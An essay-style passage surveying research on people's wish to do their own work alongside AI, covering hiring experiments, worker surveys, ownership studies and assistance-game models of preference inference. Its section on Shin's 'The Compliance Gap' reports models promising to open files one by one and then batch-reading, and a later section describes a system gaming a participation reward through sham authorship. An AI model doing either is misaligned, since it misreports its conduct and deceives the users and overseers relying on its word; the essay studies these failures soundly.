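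People who would delegate at least a little described how they wanted the AI to do the task. They asked for help or guidance in about two thirds of the usable descriptions, asked the AI to do the task in nearly half, and asked for both in a quarter. Wheeler and colleagues stress that people want to keep authority over important steps, but people explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8 per cent of the descriptions. Others may have taken that authority for granted.

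### Appeals against a hiring system

If people want control mainly because they distrust AI systems, they should want it less when the systems make fewer mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested a version of this prediction in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each of 1,919 American job seekers chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and which procedural features they offered. These included an appeal to a human after a rejection, the option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), and an independent audit for bias.

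An appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points, an opt-out by 12.9 and an audit by 6.8. Having a human make the final decision raised it by 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent (28.5 points).

If applicants value an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should value it more when errors are more common. If they expect it to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. Since a 20-point cut in errors is worth 28.5 points of choice, saving those 10 extra applicants should make the appeal worth about 14 points more. The measured increase was 0.1 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.0 to 2.2.

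Wang and colleagues decided beforehand to treat a change as negligible if its whole interval fell within 5 points of zero. By this standard, the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all had negligible effects. The appeal is the most informative of the three, because the opt-out leads to a human whose accuracy was not stated in the experiment, and the audit checks for bias against groups instead of reviewing individual rejections.

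This is good evidence against the simplest form of the sceptic's view, but it leaves other explanations open. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may expect appeals to work less well when a system makes more mistakes. People comparing two columns of features may also just count the attractive ones. Offering an appeal would then make a system more attractive by the same amount at every error rate, even if people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes.

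The value of human involvement was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10 per cent, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The overall fall was 4.6 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 6.7, so the test could not rule out a change larger than 5 points. This doesn't support the error-correction account, which predicts that the value rises with the error rate. But the fall was not significant in a different statistical model, so the result doesn't establish that the value falls as errors increase.

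The applicants were also judging how a company should treat them, and nobody offered them a part in the screening. An appeal or an opt-out is a kind of decision right, since the applicant chooses whether to use it, but when a human recruiter makes the decision, the recruiter is the one taking part. The experiment suggests that people may value a right to challenge an AI system for reasons beyond correcting its mistakes. It provides little evidence about whether someone would rather write her own book.

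### Which parts of their jobs workers would keep

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,500 American workers rated tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, workers' average desire to have AI do the whole task was above the midpoint of the scale. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1 per cent. When workers were at least moderately in favour of having AI do a task, their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work.

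Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was modest (−0.28). They were also less keen when they feared losing their jobs (−0.22), a reason for keeping a task that is unrelated to valuing the work itself. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), a later study that used the same question, similarly reports that workers were more willing to delegate tasks they found less meaningful or satisfying.

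Shao and colleagues also conclude that in 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers want more human agency than AI experts consider necessary. Workers and experts chose the same level in 26.9 per cent, so workers chose a lower level in the remaining 25.6 per cent. But the survey asked how much collaboration with the AI would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered "considerable" may have meant only that the AI would do the job badly alone. The gap may therefore reflect a disagreement about what AI could do in early 2025, so it is weak evidence that workers want to take part in tasks AI can do well.

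### Ownership, motivation and enjoyment after AI help

Surveys like these ask people to predict what they would want. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, instead had people recall two creative works of their own, one made with AI and one without, and rate the experience of making each. They ran the study with 201 Americans, then a preregistered replication with 250 Britons. The table gives the average difference in favour of working without AI, divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences.

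| Measure | American study | British study |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling authentic while making the work | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Positive feelings | 0.58 | 0.66 |

These differences are medium to large, but AI may not have caused them. People chose when to use AI and may have used it for projects they cared about less. In the British study, they also rated the AI-assisted works lower in quality, so some of the difference may come from disappointment with the result. Lower effort statistically accounted for only 0.16 of the 1.24-point fall in authenticity, on a seven-point scale. This is slight evidence against the idea that people mainly miss the difficulty, which is the source of value in Bradford's account.

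Writing experiments can compare assisted and unassisted work more directly. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), generic AI suggestions lowered writers' sense that the text was theirs by 1.03 points, and coaching from an AI with a persona lowered it by 0.85. Personalising the help raised it by 0.43. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which whole-paragraph suggestions reduced ownership more than single-sentence ones. Writers also felt more ownership when they worked the suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them.

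People's sense of ownership therefore depends partly on how much they contribute. But personalised help need not give a writer more to do, so a system that maximised her sense of ownership could imitate her style and still write nearly everything, which would be close to sham participation. Encouraging her to write longer prompts at least gives her a larger part in the work.

The evidence on enjoyment is mixed. In a virtual-reality game described in *What Can I Do for You* (2026), an AI companion that played by itself reduced players' workload the most, but players rated this mode much lower on enjoyment, autonomy and challenge than modes in which they interacted with the companion. Some said it was hardly a game, as Suits would have expected. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found that people enjoyed a set of tasks more overall when they used Microsoft's assistant Copilot, though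 their enjoyment of personal reflection did not change significantly. The effect of AI help on enjoyment evidently depends on the task and on how much the AI leaves the person to do.

*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied whether poetry readers could see AI interpretations. Readers who relied heavily on the interpretations scored closer to the AI's standard but enjoyed the poems less and felt less capable. However, readers chose how heavily to rely on the AI, so those who were already bored or unsure may have relied on it more. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in early creative work can reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the result. When both fall, it is hard to tell whether people miss taking part or dislike the result.

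AI help can also affect what people do once it is gone. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 participants worked on reading problems, about half of them with AI help at first. On the final three problems, which everyone did without help, the AI group solved 76 per cent on average and the others 89 per cent, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more problems. The paper attributes this to lower persistence and motivation, but people who have practised less may also skip problems because they find them harder. Either way, the lost skill is a bad result of delegation and doesn't show that people value taking part for its own sake.

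### Enjoyment traded against accuracy

In most of these studies, doing the work oneself also changes the quality of the result, or at least people's expectations of it. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by stating the quality in advance. In two preregistered experiments, 800 participants in total acted as managers who assigned projects to either an AI system or a human worker. They knew how accurate each would be, and how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than her usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

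In the first experiment, the managers needed about 3.5 points of enjoyment to make up for each point of accuracy. They would accept a worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI if she would enjoy the project about 35 points more than her usual work. In the second experiment, they needed 2.96 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy when little depended on the project and 6.11 when a lot did. Collins and colleagues also gave these choices to 21 language models. When the stakes were high, 19 of the models gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment than people did.

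The experiments show that people will give up some quality in an imagined workplace so that someone else can enjoy her work. But the managers were not choosing for themselves, and their choices were one-off and had no real consequences. The experiments also measured only how much weight the managers gave to a worker's enjoyment, not whether she would still want to do the project if she would enjoy something else just as much.

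### The missing test

A better test would use a project that people care about and hold the quality of the result fixed. For the family history, researchers could show the woman sample chapters without telling her who wrote them, and adjust the system's writing until she liked its chapters as much as her own. Freundt and colleagues used a similar approach to find lotteries that people liked equally. The researchers would also need to check that she believed the finished books would be equally good.

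They could then offer her four arrangements and vary how much they paid her to accept each one. Suppose the book is worth 10 points to her whoever writes it, and writing it takes 3 points of effort. The 6 points she gains from writing it might come from being the author or from enjoyment and new skills.

| Arrangement | Value if the 6 is for being the author | Value if the 6 is for enjoyment and skill |
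|---|---|---|
| The system writes the book | 10 | 10 |
| The system writes it, but she can overrule any chapter | 10 | 10 |
| She writes a book, but the family receives the system's | 7 | 13 |
| She writes the book the family receives | 13 | 13 |

If the researchers offered only the first and last arrangements, they would find that she preferred to write by 3 points in both cases, but they could not tell why. The third arrangement separates the explanations because it gives her the practice and the pleasant evenings without making her the author of the family's book. The second tests whether she values a decision right. In this example she does not, but someone who gave something up for that right when she had no bad chapters to guard against would value the right itself.

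Writing pages nobody will use may be less enjoyable, so the researchers would have to measure her enjoyment in the third and fourth arrangements. Otherwise, they might mistake lost enjoyment for the value of being the author.

The test would also have to last long enough to see whether the wish fades as people get used to a substitute. Even brief use may change behaviour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people first assigned to do two tasks with AI later chose to use it more often than people who had first worked alone. Some of those who declined AI said they preferred to think independently. But the greater use could come from habit or from learning how to use the tool, and two tasks are too few to show what happens to a long-standing attachment.

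Researchers could instead follow three groups for a year as they handle projects that come up every month. One group would delegate every project, another would do every project alone, and the third would alternate. The AI system would have to stay the same throughout, since people might delegate more just because it had improved. Every few months, the researchers would again measure how much each person would give up to do the next project herself.

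If this amount fell equally in all three groups, people had probably tired of the projects. If it fell among those who alternated but not among those who worked alone, getting used to the system would be a good explanation, since the people who alternated would have kept much of their skill. If it fell only among those who always delegated, they might have stopped wanting to do the work because they had become worse at it.

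## Whether an AI system can learn and respect the wish to take part

Even a year-long experiment would mostly describe people in general, but an AI system deals with one person at a time and often has only their request to go on. "I want to turn these letters into a family history" specifies the result but not who should do the writing.

People seldom mention a wish to take part because they have seldom had to. A typewriter can't do the writing for them, and among friends custom usually settles the matter. If a man admits that he is nervous about a wedding speech, his friends usually offer advice rather than a finished speech. The woman with the letters also may not know her own wish until she opens a finished chapter about her grandmother and finds that she minds.

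The usual training of chatbots does little to help them learn or respect a user's wish to take part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these people typically answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than judging as the eventual users. On that test, a polished chapter will probably beat a list of questions about the grandmother, and the person comparing them loses nothing if the system writes the chapter.

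### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an AI system play together and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The system starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her, so it has a reason to find out what she wants before doing anything drastic.

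The model allows the reward to depend on who does what as well as on the outcome, so under one value of θ a chapter she writes can receive a higher reward than the same chapter written by the system. But the system can learn that she has this preference only if the designer has included such a value among the candidates. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each candidate is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability it gave to what she just did, so a candidate that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

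Suppose a woman spends every evening writing her family history because she wants to do it herself. An AI system twice offers her a chapter guaranteed to be as good as her own, and she refuses both times. The system's designer assumed that people decline such help either because they doubt its quality or because they don't much want a family history. In the system's model, doubters refuse a guaranteed chapter with probability 0.1 and uninterested people with probability 0.9. If the two explanations start at even odds, her two refusals make the odds 81 to 1 that she is uninterested, so the system wrongly assigns that explanation a probability of about 99 per cent.

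The system can also include the possibility that she wants to write it herself, with starting odds of 1 to 99 relative to her being uninterested. If she is nine times as likely to spend an evening writing when she wants to write it herself as when she is uninterested, three such evenings change the odds to 729 to 99, or 88 per cent. A designer can therefore think the wish to take part is very unlikely and still build a system that detects it.

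The designer needs a list of candidate utility functions that is long enough to include one that values authorship and short enough for the person's choices to narrow it down. If the list included every conceivable utility function, one would assign a value of 1 to exactly what she has done so far, as with the twitching robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that her behaviour can't rule out that function in favour of a more sensible one.

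People's mistakes also make their preferences harder to infer. Systems that learn from choices commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is its expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With β = 1, a woman who values writing the book at 11 and delegating it at 10 will write it 73 per cent of the time. So will the overconfident writer from the earlier example, who overrates her own book by 6 points, and a system can't tell the two apart by watching more of the same choices.

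Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system should assume people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and give more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. In the family history example, a choice the writer makes after comparing the system's sample chapters with her own would count for more than a quick "no thanks". This helps with careless errors, but much less with the misjudgment of a proud writer who has thought about her talent for years.

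### Why she said no

Refusing help is the most obvious sign that a person wants to do something themselves, but people also refuse for other reasons, such as doubt about the system's quality. Suppose the system at first considers these two explanations equally likely.

| Probability that she refuses | She doubts the quality | She wants to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary offer to write the chapter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
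| An offer of guaranteed equal quality | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If she refuses the ordinary offer, the odds stay even, because she was equally likely to refuse it under either motive. A hundred such refusals would teach the system nothing more. If she refuses the guaranteed offer, the probability that she wants to do the work herself rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. If she accepts it, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 0.18. So the system learns by changing the offer to one where her likely answer depends on her motive.

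She also has to believe the guarantee, and up to a third of participants in the prize-box experiments didn't believe the stated odds. If a third of doubters disbelieve the guarantee and still refuse with probability 0.9, doubters as a whole refuse with probability of about 0.37. Her refusal then raises the probability that she wants to do the work only to 0.69. Sample chapters with the authors' names removed would be more convincing than a promise.

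A refusal can also mean that the proposal was too much trouble to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes to a piece of work, which the user accepts or rejects. In their model the chance that she accepts is

σ(κ × [Δ*V* − ρ*g*(*d*)]), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here Δ*V* is how much better the changed version is by her own standards, *d* is the size of the change, and *g* turns size into difficulty of checking. The number ρ measures how much that difficulty puts her off, and κ measures how decisively she responds. In one of their illustrations, Δ*V* equals *d*, *g*(*d*) is *d*², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1, which gives these results:

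| Size of the change | Gain less the burden of checking | Chance that she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |

The assistant learns most about ρ from her answers when the change has a size of about 3. A tiny change is so easy to check that almost everyone would give the same answer whatever their ρ, and nearly everyone refuses an enormous one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the most informative proposal is always one she is more likely to refuse than accept. An assistant that suggests only what she is likely to accept will therefore learn too little about her.

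Zhu and colleagues' model has no place for a user who wants to do the work herself. The assistant is rewarded only for the value of the final version, and the user's parameters cover which versions she likes and how she responds to proposals. Suppose she turns down a draft chapter because she means to write it herself. An assistant that attributes the refusal to the effort of checking the draft will make smaller suggestions, and if she accepts those out of politeness or fatigue, it may end up writing her book a sentence at a time. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, so their results don't show how real people would react, but the example illustrates how an assistant that is trying to learn what a user wants can become a nuisance when its model leaves out the real reason for her refusal.

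### Rewards that cover only the text

If the woman states her wish, whether a system acts on it depends partly on whether its training rewarded what it did or only what it said. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) examines a related failure, in which an AI system agrees to follow a procedure and then does something else. For example, an auditor might ask a system to open fifty files one at a time, and it might agree but then summarise them all with a single command.

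Shin offers a theorem about why this happens. Let *y* be the text a system produces and *b* its conduct, such as the commands it issues. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The user's utility depends on the conduct, and on the text only through the conduct.
- The reward in training depends only on the text.
- The same text can accompany different conduct.

Under the three assumptions, two systems that write the same words receive the same reward, even if one read every file and the other read none. This is the earlier argument about two histories with the same end, with the text in place of the final state. It follows that the reward doesn't favour a system that keeps its word. It doesn't follow that a gap between promised and actual compliance is inevitable on average, as Shin concludes, because a system that promised to read every file and did so would score just as well. To reach that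 conclusion, Shin adds that training rewards agreeable promises and that systems drift towards shortcuts. Both claims are plausible, but they are about how training works in practice and don't follow from the assumptions.

In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could open each one or use a batch command. Shin tested four wordings, running each ten times per model. The table gives the average percentage of files each model opened individually under two of the wordings.

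| Model | "check these files" | "do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 |

The paper puts most weight on the column of zeros, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten of those sessions. But the zeros are weak evidence of disobedience, because "check these files" doesn't by itself forbid a batch command. When the wording did forbid it, four of the six models mostly or always complied. Under the default wording, a single correction partway through a session also fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

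The more useful finding is that compliance varied widely between tasks. When told to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97 per cent of the time, but hid personal data before analysing it only 4 per cent of the time. Shin attributes this to the fact that written reasons make an answer look better, while the order of steps isn't visible in it. Shin also asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether a system had followed its instructions. The system had done so in 15 sessions, and the majority didn't recognise any of them.

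All these instructions concern how the system should do its own work. A wish to take part concerns how much of the work the system should leave to the person. That person can more easily notice a breach, because the woman knows whether she wrote her chapter. The people who score answers during training don't know this, and if they see only a good chapter and a friendly message about "your book", their scores will favour the system that wrote it for her. The same problem arises for agents whose reward depends only on a final state.

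### Goals that take shape along the way

An assistance game assumes that θ exists before play begins. Fourati and colleagues argue that for some tasks nothing of the kind exists yet. They call the standard by which someone judges a result her target, and they distinguish three things that working with an AI system can do to it. It can reveal a target she already had but couldn't put into words, it can make a vague one more precise, or it can create a new one. In symbols, her next target is

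*G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ),

where *H*ₜ is everything that has passed between them so far, including the drafts she has seen and what she made of them. If different histories would lead her to different targets, then the target she has at the start doesn't determine the one she will have at the end, and a system that serves the first one perfectly can still produce something she doesn't want.

In their example, a man asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After looking at several, he realises that he wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. Even a full description of the modern coffee shop would not have captured that.

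One could reply that a good enough model of the man could predict where he would end up and draw the café at once. Fourati and colleagues answer that predicting a whole course of exploration is much harder than predicting a current taste, because each exchange alters the next and small errors build up. A system that predicted each step with 90 per cent accuracy would get 20 steps in a row right only about 12 per cent of the time. But it doesn't need to get every step right. Many different conversations might end at the same café, and people who know a friend well often choose a gift she would never have thought of.

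Fourati and colleagues have a better answer. Even if the system correctly predicts which café the man would come to like, he may turn it down because he hasn't made the comparisons that would have led him to like it. The critic can respond by letting the system add a persuasive explanation. Fourati and colleagues reply that the explanation then replaces the missing comparisons, so he has still helped form the target, though more quickly.

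This is true, but it concedes a good deal, because someone who only reads one explanation plays a small part. That would hardly satisfy a person who cares about having a hand in the picture, though a person who cares only about the picture has lost nothing. The reply also leads to the problem of manipulation. If a system can bring him to endorse any of several cafés by choosing which explanation to give, there isn't one endpoint for it to predict, and it is choosing his target for him. Fourati and colleagues recognise this danger and want people to be able to inspect and reverse the steps by which a target changed.

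Their argument supports involving a person in judging the work much better than it supports involving her in making it. The woman could find out what book she wants by reading and rejecting the system's drafts, without writing a line. Once she has settled on a plan, she could leave the rest to the system, as Fourati and colleagues say of designers who explore first and automate later. They intend the argument to hold even for people who don't value participation at all, so it gives a separate reason for keeping people involved and can't show that anyone has a preference for agency.

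A system cannot always learn at the outset what someone will want. If the woman's wish to write grows out of an evening with the letters, no question on the first day could have uncovered it. Fourati and colleagues suggest looking for such effects by giving people with similar starting aims different sequences of suggestions. If their standards for judging the work then diverged systematically, it would be hard to argue that the system was only uncovering what they already wanted.

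### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers build an AI system to follow the norms of its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than to match a person's preferences. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision rather than making it for her, and it lets her values change without manipulating them.

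In human professions, such norms can determine how much of the work is left to the client. A ghostwriter who receives a box of letters writes the book. An editor waits for a manuscript and marks it up, and a writing teacher sets an exercise and may refuse to supply the opening sentence. None of them needs to estimate whether being the author is worth 4 or 6 points to the client, because she has already indicated roughly what part she wants by choosing which of them to hire.

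A general assistant loses most of this advantage. It can act as ghostwriter, editor or teacher, and the woman doesn't choose between these roles by opening the app. Under the ideal of a good assistant, it should respect her wish to take part, but it still has to find out whether she has one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that their assistant would have to learn each user's preferences. The norm helps most when she has no settled view about who should write the chapter, or when the system itself has shaped her view. In those cases there may be no preference that deserves to decide the matter, but a norm can still require the system to wait.

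Developers already publish norms of this kind. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, whether it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude depends largely on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The constitution notes that someone who asks for help with code may not want to learn to program, though some people do. In an example from the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, a company sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints. The model should keep giving hints even when the pupil tells it to ignore that instruction and solve the problem.

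Both examples concern learning, which is the easiest case because skill counts as a result. In the tutoring example, it is also the company that wants to leave the pupil some work, while the pupil wants the answer. The woman with the letters may already write well and have no interest in improving. A guideline to watch for people who want to learn gives a system no particular reason to consider her.

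### A part in name only

Suppose a designer rewards the system whenever "the human did it", adding the woman's 6 points to the score if she is the author, and also counts her effort. Somebody must then define authorship in a form that a computer can check. If they choose a simple definition, such as whoever completes the file, the system can earn the points by writing the whole book and asking her to press the last key.

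| | Score | True value to her |
|---|---|---|
| She writes the book | 8 − 3 + 6 = 11 | 11 |
| The system writes it and she presses the last key | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 |

This is sham participation, and it scores 5 points higher. The original objective gave the system no incentive to pretend, but the revised one adds a bonus for an arrangement that gives her nothing she wanted, so the system now has an incentive to assure her that the book is hers.

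Stricter definitions of authorship are of limited help, because each measures something that usually accompanies authorship, and a capable system can produce that without making the person the author. If the designer requires a writer to type half the words, the system can dictate them to her, and if she must make twenty decisions, it can ask her about twenty commas.

A more promising test is whether the result would have changed if she had acted differently. If she had pressed the key a moment later or with another finger, the family would have received the same book, so its contents didn't depend on her. But if she had written a different chapter about her grandmother, they would have read that one instead. Measures of empowerment build on this dependence, but someone still has to say which differences matter, as with the 20 typefaces.

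A token part can be harmless. A mayor who cuts the ribbon on a bridge does nothing to build it, but nobody is deceived about who did. A grandchild who chooses the photograph for the cover may be delighted with that. The problem arises when the system, or the people who score it, count a token part as a real share of the work.

### How the remedies fail

A designer who wants an AI system to leave people a part in their own projects has several options, and some fail in ways that are easier to notice and undo than others.

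| Remedy | Main way it fails |
|---|---|
| A term for participation in the reward | The system arranges a sham, or leaves work to people who don't want it |
| A constraint that reserves some of the work | It reserves the wrong part |
| Asking | The question annoys, leads, or comes before she knows |
| Offering degrees of help | Many small offers add up to the whole task |
| Leaving the default with the person | She doesn't ask for help she would have liked |

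Besides being vulnerable to shams, the term in the reward needs a number, and a fixed 6 is wrong for most people. A man who places no value on being the author gets 5 from writing the book himself and 10 from delegating it. A system with the fixed bonus, even if it could detect every sham, scores his writing at 11 and so leaves him to write the book. An assistance game could improve on this by estimating the number for each person, but the estimate would depend on the candidates and the evidence discussed above.

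Constraints are harder to trade away. If a system must leave the woman at least one chapter, it cannot write them all, however much better the book would be. But suppose the book has ten chapters and she cares about the one on her grandmother. Writing that chapter while the system does the rest gives her 12.5. If the remaining value, effort and loss of quality are spread evenly over the other nine, writing one of those gives her about 9.8, slightly less than the 10 she gets from having no part at all. A constraint that assigns her a chapter at random would therefore make her worse off nine times in ten. Letting her choose the chapter works much better, but most of the benefit then comes from her choice rather than from the requirement that she write one.

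That suggests the system should ask her. Let *p* be the probability that being the author is worth 6 to her rather than nothing. If the system doesn't ask, and *p* is below five sixths, its best choice is to write the book itself, which gives her 10. If it asks and she answers accurately, she gets 11 with probability *p* and 10 otherwise, an average of 10 + *p*. Asking therefore gains her *p* points, minus the bother of answering. For a family history, *p* might be a half, and a short question is well worth it. For a change to an airline booking, *p* might be one in fifty, and being asked every time would soon bother her more than it helped.

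The answer also depends on how the system words the question. "Shall I save you the trouble of writing this?" and "Would you like to write this one yourself?" offer the same choice but will probably get different answers. A system that does better when people delegate has an incentive to use the first wording. Asking only once, on the first day, also assumes that the user already knows what she wants to do herself, which Fourati and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

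Offering degrees of help avoids some of this, because she can answer by choosing. The system might offer to transcribe the letters, suggest an order for the chapters, draft the dull ones, or write the whole book. If she accepts everything except help with the chapter on her grandmother, the system learns more than it would from a yes or no to the whole book. But each offer may seem only slightly bigger than the last, as when an outline leads to an opening paragraph and then a page. She may accept each one gladly and find in the spring that she has written very little. If the difficulty was part of what she valued, even the outline may have done her more harm than good. A system could reduce this risk by showing her now and then how much of the book is her own work, provided that it reports this honestly.

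The last option is for the system to leave the writing alone until she asks. This makes a wrong guess easier to correct, although the scores in the example count against it. Someone wrongly left to write the book loses 5 points, while someone who wanted to write it loses only 1 if the system does it for her. But he can ask the system to take over on the first evening that the work bores him, whereas she can't easily recover what she lost. She can delete the finished book, but she has read it, and it will influence whatever she writes about her grandmother afterwards.

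There is good reason for the system to leave projects that people may want to do themselves to them unless they ask for help, and to go ahead with bookings and tax forms. Someone still has to sort the tasks, and people will disagree about where cooking or letters of condolence belong. This default also works only for people who know what they could ask for. Someone who has never seen a system transcribe old handwriting may spend the winter doing it herself without wanting to. The system can tell her once that it can do this, then wait for her to ask.
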